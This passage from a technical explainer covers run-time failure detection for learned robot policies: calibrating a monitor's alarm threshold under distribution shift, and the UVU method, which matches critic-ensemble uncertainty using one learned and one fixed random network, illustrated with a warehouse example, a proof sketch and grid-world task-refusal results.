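A deployed policy chooses different actions from those in the log and reaches different states, so the old and new scores are no longer exchangeable. Suppose 80% of the robot's decisions resemble the calibration data, where 10% of the scores exceed the threshold, and 20% come from a new part of the warehouse, where half do. The overall rate is then 18% instead of 10%. The rate could instead fall if the networks agree in the new area but are wrong.

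*UNIQ* acknowledges this and describes two remedies that it does not use. One gives more weight to calibration cases that are more common in deployment, which requires an estimate of how much more common they are and fails for states with no calibration data nearby. The other adjusts the threshold after each new score:

$$\hat q_{t+1} = \hat q_t - \eta\,\big(\delta - \mathbf{1}[\alpha_t > \hat q_t]\big)$$

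The indicator is 1 if the score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With δ = 0.1 and η = 1, a score above the threshold raises it by 0.9 and any other score lowers it by 0.1, so the increases and decreases cancel out when one score in ten exceeds the threshold.

Such updates can teach a monitor to accept failures. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* compared updating its threshold after every simulated run with updating it only after successful ones:

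| Threshold updated after | False alarm rate | Share of failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 0.5% | 29.4% |
| Successful runs only | 8.2% | 94.1% |

Failing runs tend to have high scores, so including them in the updates probably raised the threshold until most failures fell below it. With the threshold updated only from successful runs, the false alarm rate stayed near the target except when several conditions changed at once.

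Even under ideal conditions, calibration on ordinary data limits only false alarms. Limiting misses requires examples of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) says that its own detector would need both successful and failed runs for a guarantee. For critics, the examples would have to include errors the critics share, which can't be found by looking for disagreement.

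### One network in place of an ensemble

A run-time warning also has to be cheap enough to compute at every step. Universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), the method that Zanger and colleagues propose, replaces the ensemble with a pair of networks. One of them, g, keeps its random starting weights. The other, h, learns by temporal differences from a synthetic reward that g defines:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\,g(s',a')$$

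Here a′ is the action that the policy under evaluation would take next. The Bellman target for h is r_g + γh(s′,a′), and the warning signal is the squared gap

$$\big(h(s,a)-g(s,a)\big)^2$$

The synthetic reward makes g the exact value function of this artificial problem. If the data cover everything the policy does, h can recover g; otherwise h has to extrapolate, and a gap between the two remains.

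In the warehouse corridor, let g be 0.5 for driving forward, −0.3 for going straight at the junction and 1.2 for turning right. The log contains no right turns, so h must extrapolate for that action. Suppose it gives 0.2.

| | Policy goes straight | Policy turns right |
|---|---|---|
| g for the chosen exit | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| h for the chosen exit | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Synthetic reward for driving forward | 0.77 | −0.58 |
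| h for driving forward | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Squared gap for driving forward | 0 | 0.81 |

The log covers driving forward well, but UVU still gives a warning there if the policy would turn right afterwards. An ensemble with independent Bellman targets likewise passes disagreement about later actions back to earlier value estimates.

In the limit of infinitely wide networks, the two methods are equivalent. Training then applies a fixed linear operation to a network's random starting predictions and adds a part that depends on the rewards. In the gap between h and g, the reward part cancels because g supplies the rewards. What remains is the same operation applied to the difference between two independent random networks, which has twice the variance of one. Averaged over random starting weights, this gives

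$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(h(s,a)-g(s,a)\big)^2\Big] = \mathrm{Var}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

where the right-hand side is the variance of an ensemble of critics with independent targets. Zanger and colleagues also prove that averaging over M output heads is statistically equivalent to measuring the variance of M + 1 separate critics. The typical relative error of that measurement is √(2/M), or about 24% for 35 critics and 6% for 512 heads.

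The proof assumes a fixed policy and dataset, tiny training steps on all the data at once, and no separate target network. It also relies on infinite width to make the heads independent even though they share layers. In the ant mazes, finite ensembles with shared layers failed.

### Refusing tasks

The test used the grid world with colored doors, where the agent earns 1 for each correct door it opens in 50 steps. In the data, a random network had chosen the actions whenever the target was on the north or east wall. The learner refused the four door colors with the highest uncertainty and then had to attempt one of the other two.

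| Method | Grid size 5 | Grid size 8 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single DQN, random refusals | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

UVU matched the ensemble of 35 critics, and its small lead on the largest grid is within the statistical uncertainty. Instead of 35 trained critics, it used one ordinary Q-network, one learner with 512 heads and a fixed random network. The scores are for the best policy found during training, which makes all the methods look better.

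The data contained most combinations of task and layout but no record of anyone carrying out the harder tasks well. Recognizing unfamiliar inputs would therefore not have been enough. The uncertainty had to reflect the later steps of the learner's own plan.

The experiment also avoids the problem of choosing a threshold. The agent only ranks the six tasks and always refuses four, even if it could do all of them or none. An agent that has to decide whether to refuse at all would still need a calibrated cutoff.

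Because UVU reproduces ensemble variance, it also cannot detect errors that all the ensemble's members share. The network h never trains on the recorded rewards, so they can affect the gap between h and g only through the policy that the Q-network learns. The warehouse's faulty counter makes the Q-network overestimate the value of going straight, but if the robot would go straight even with a working counter, the fault does not change UVU's warning signal.
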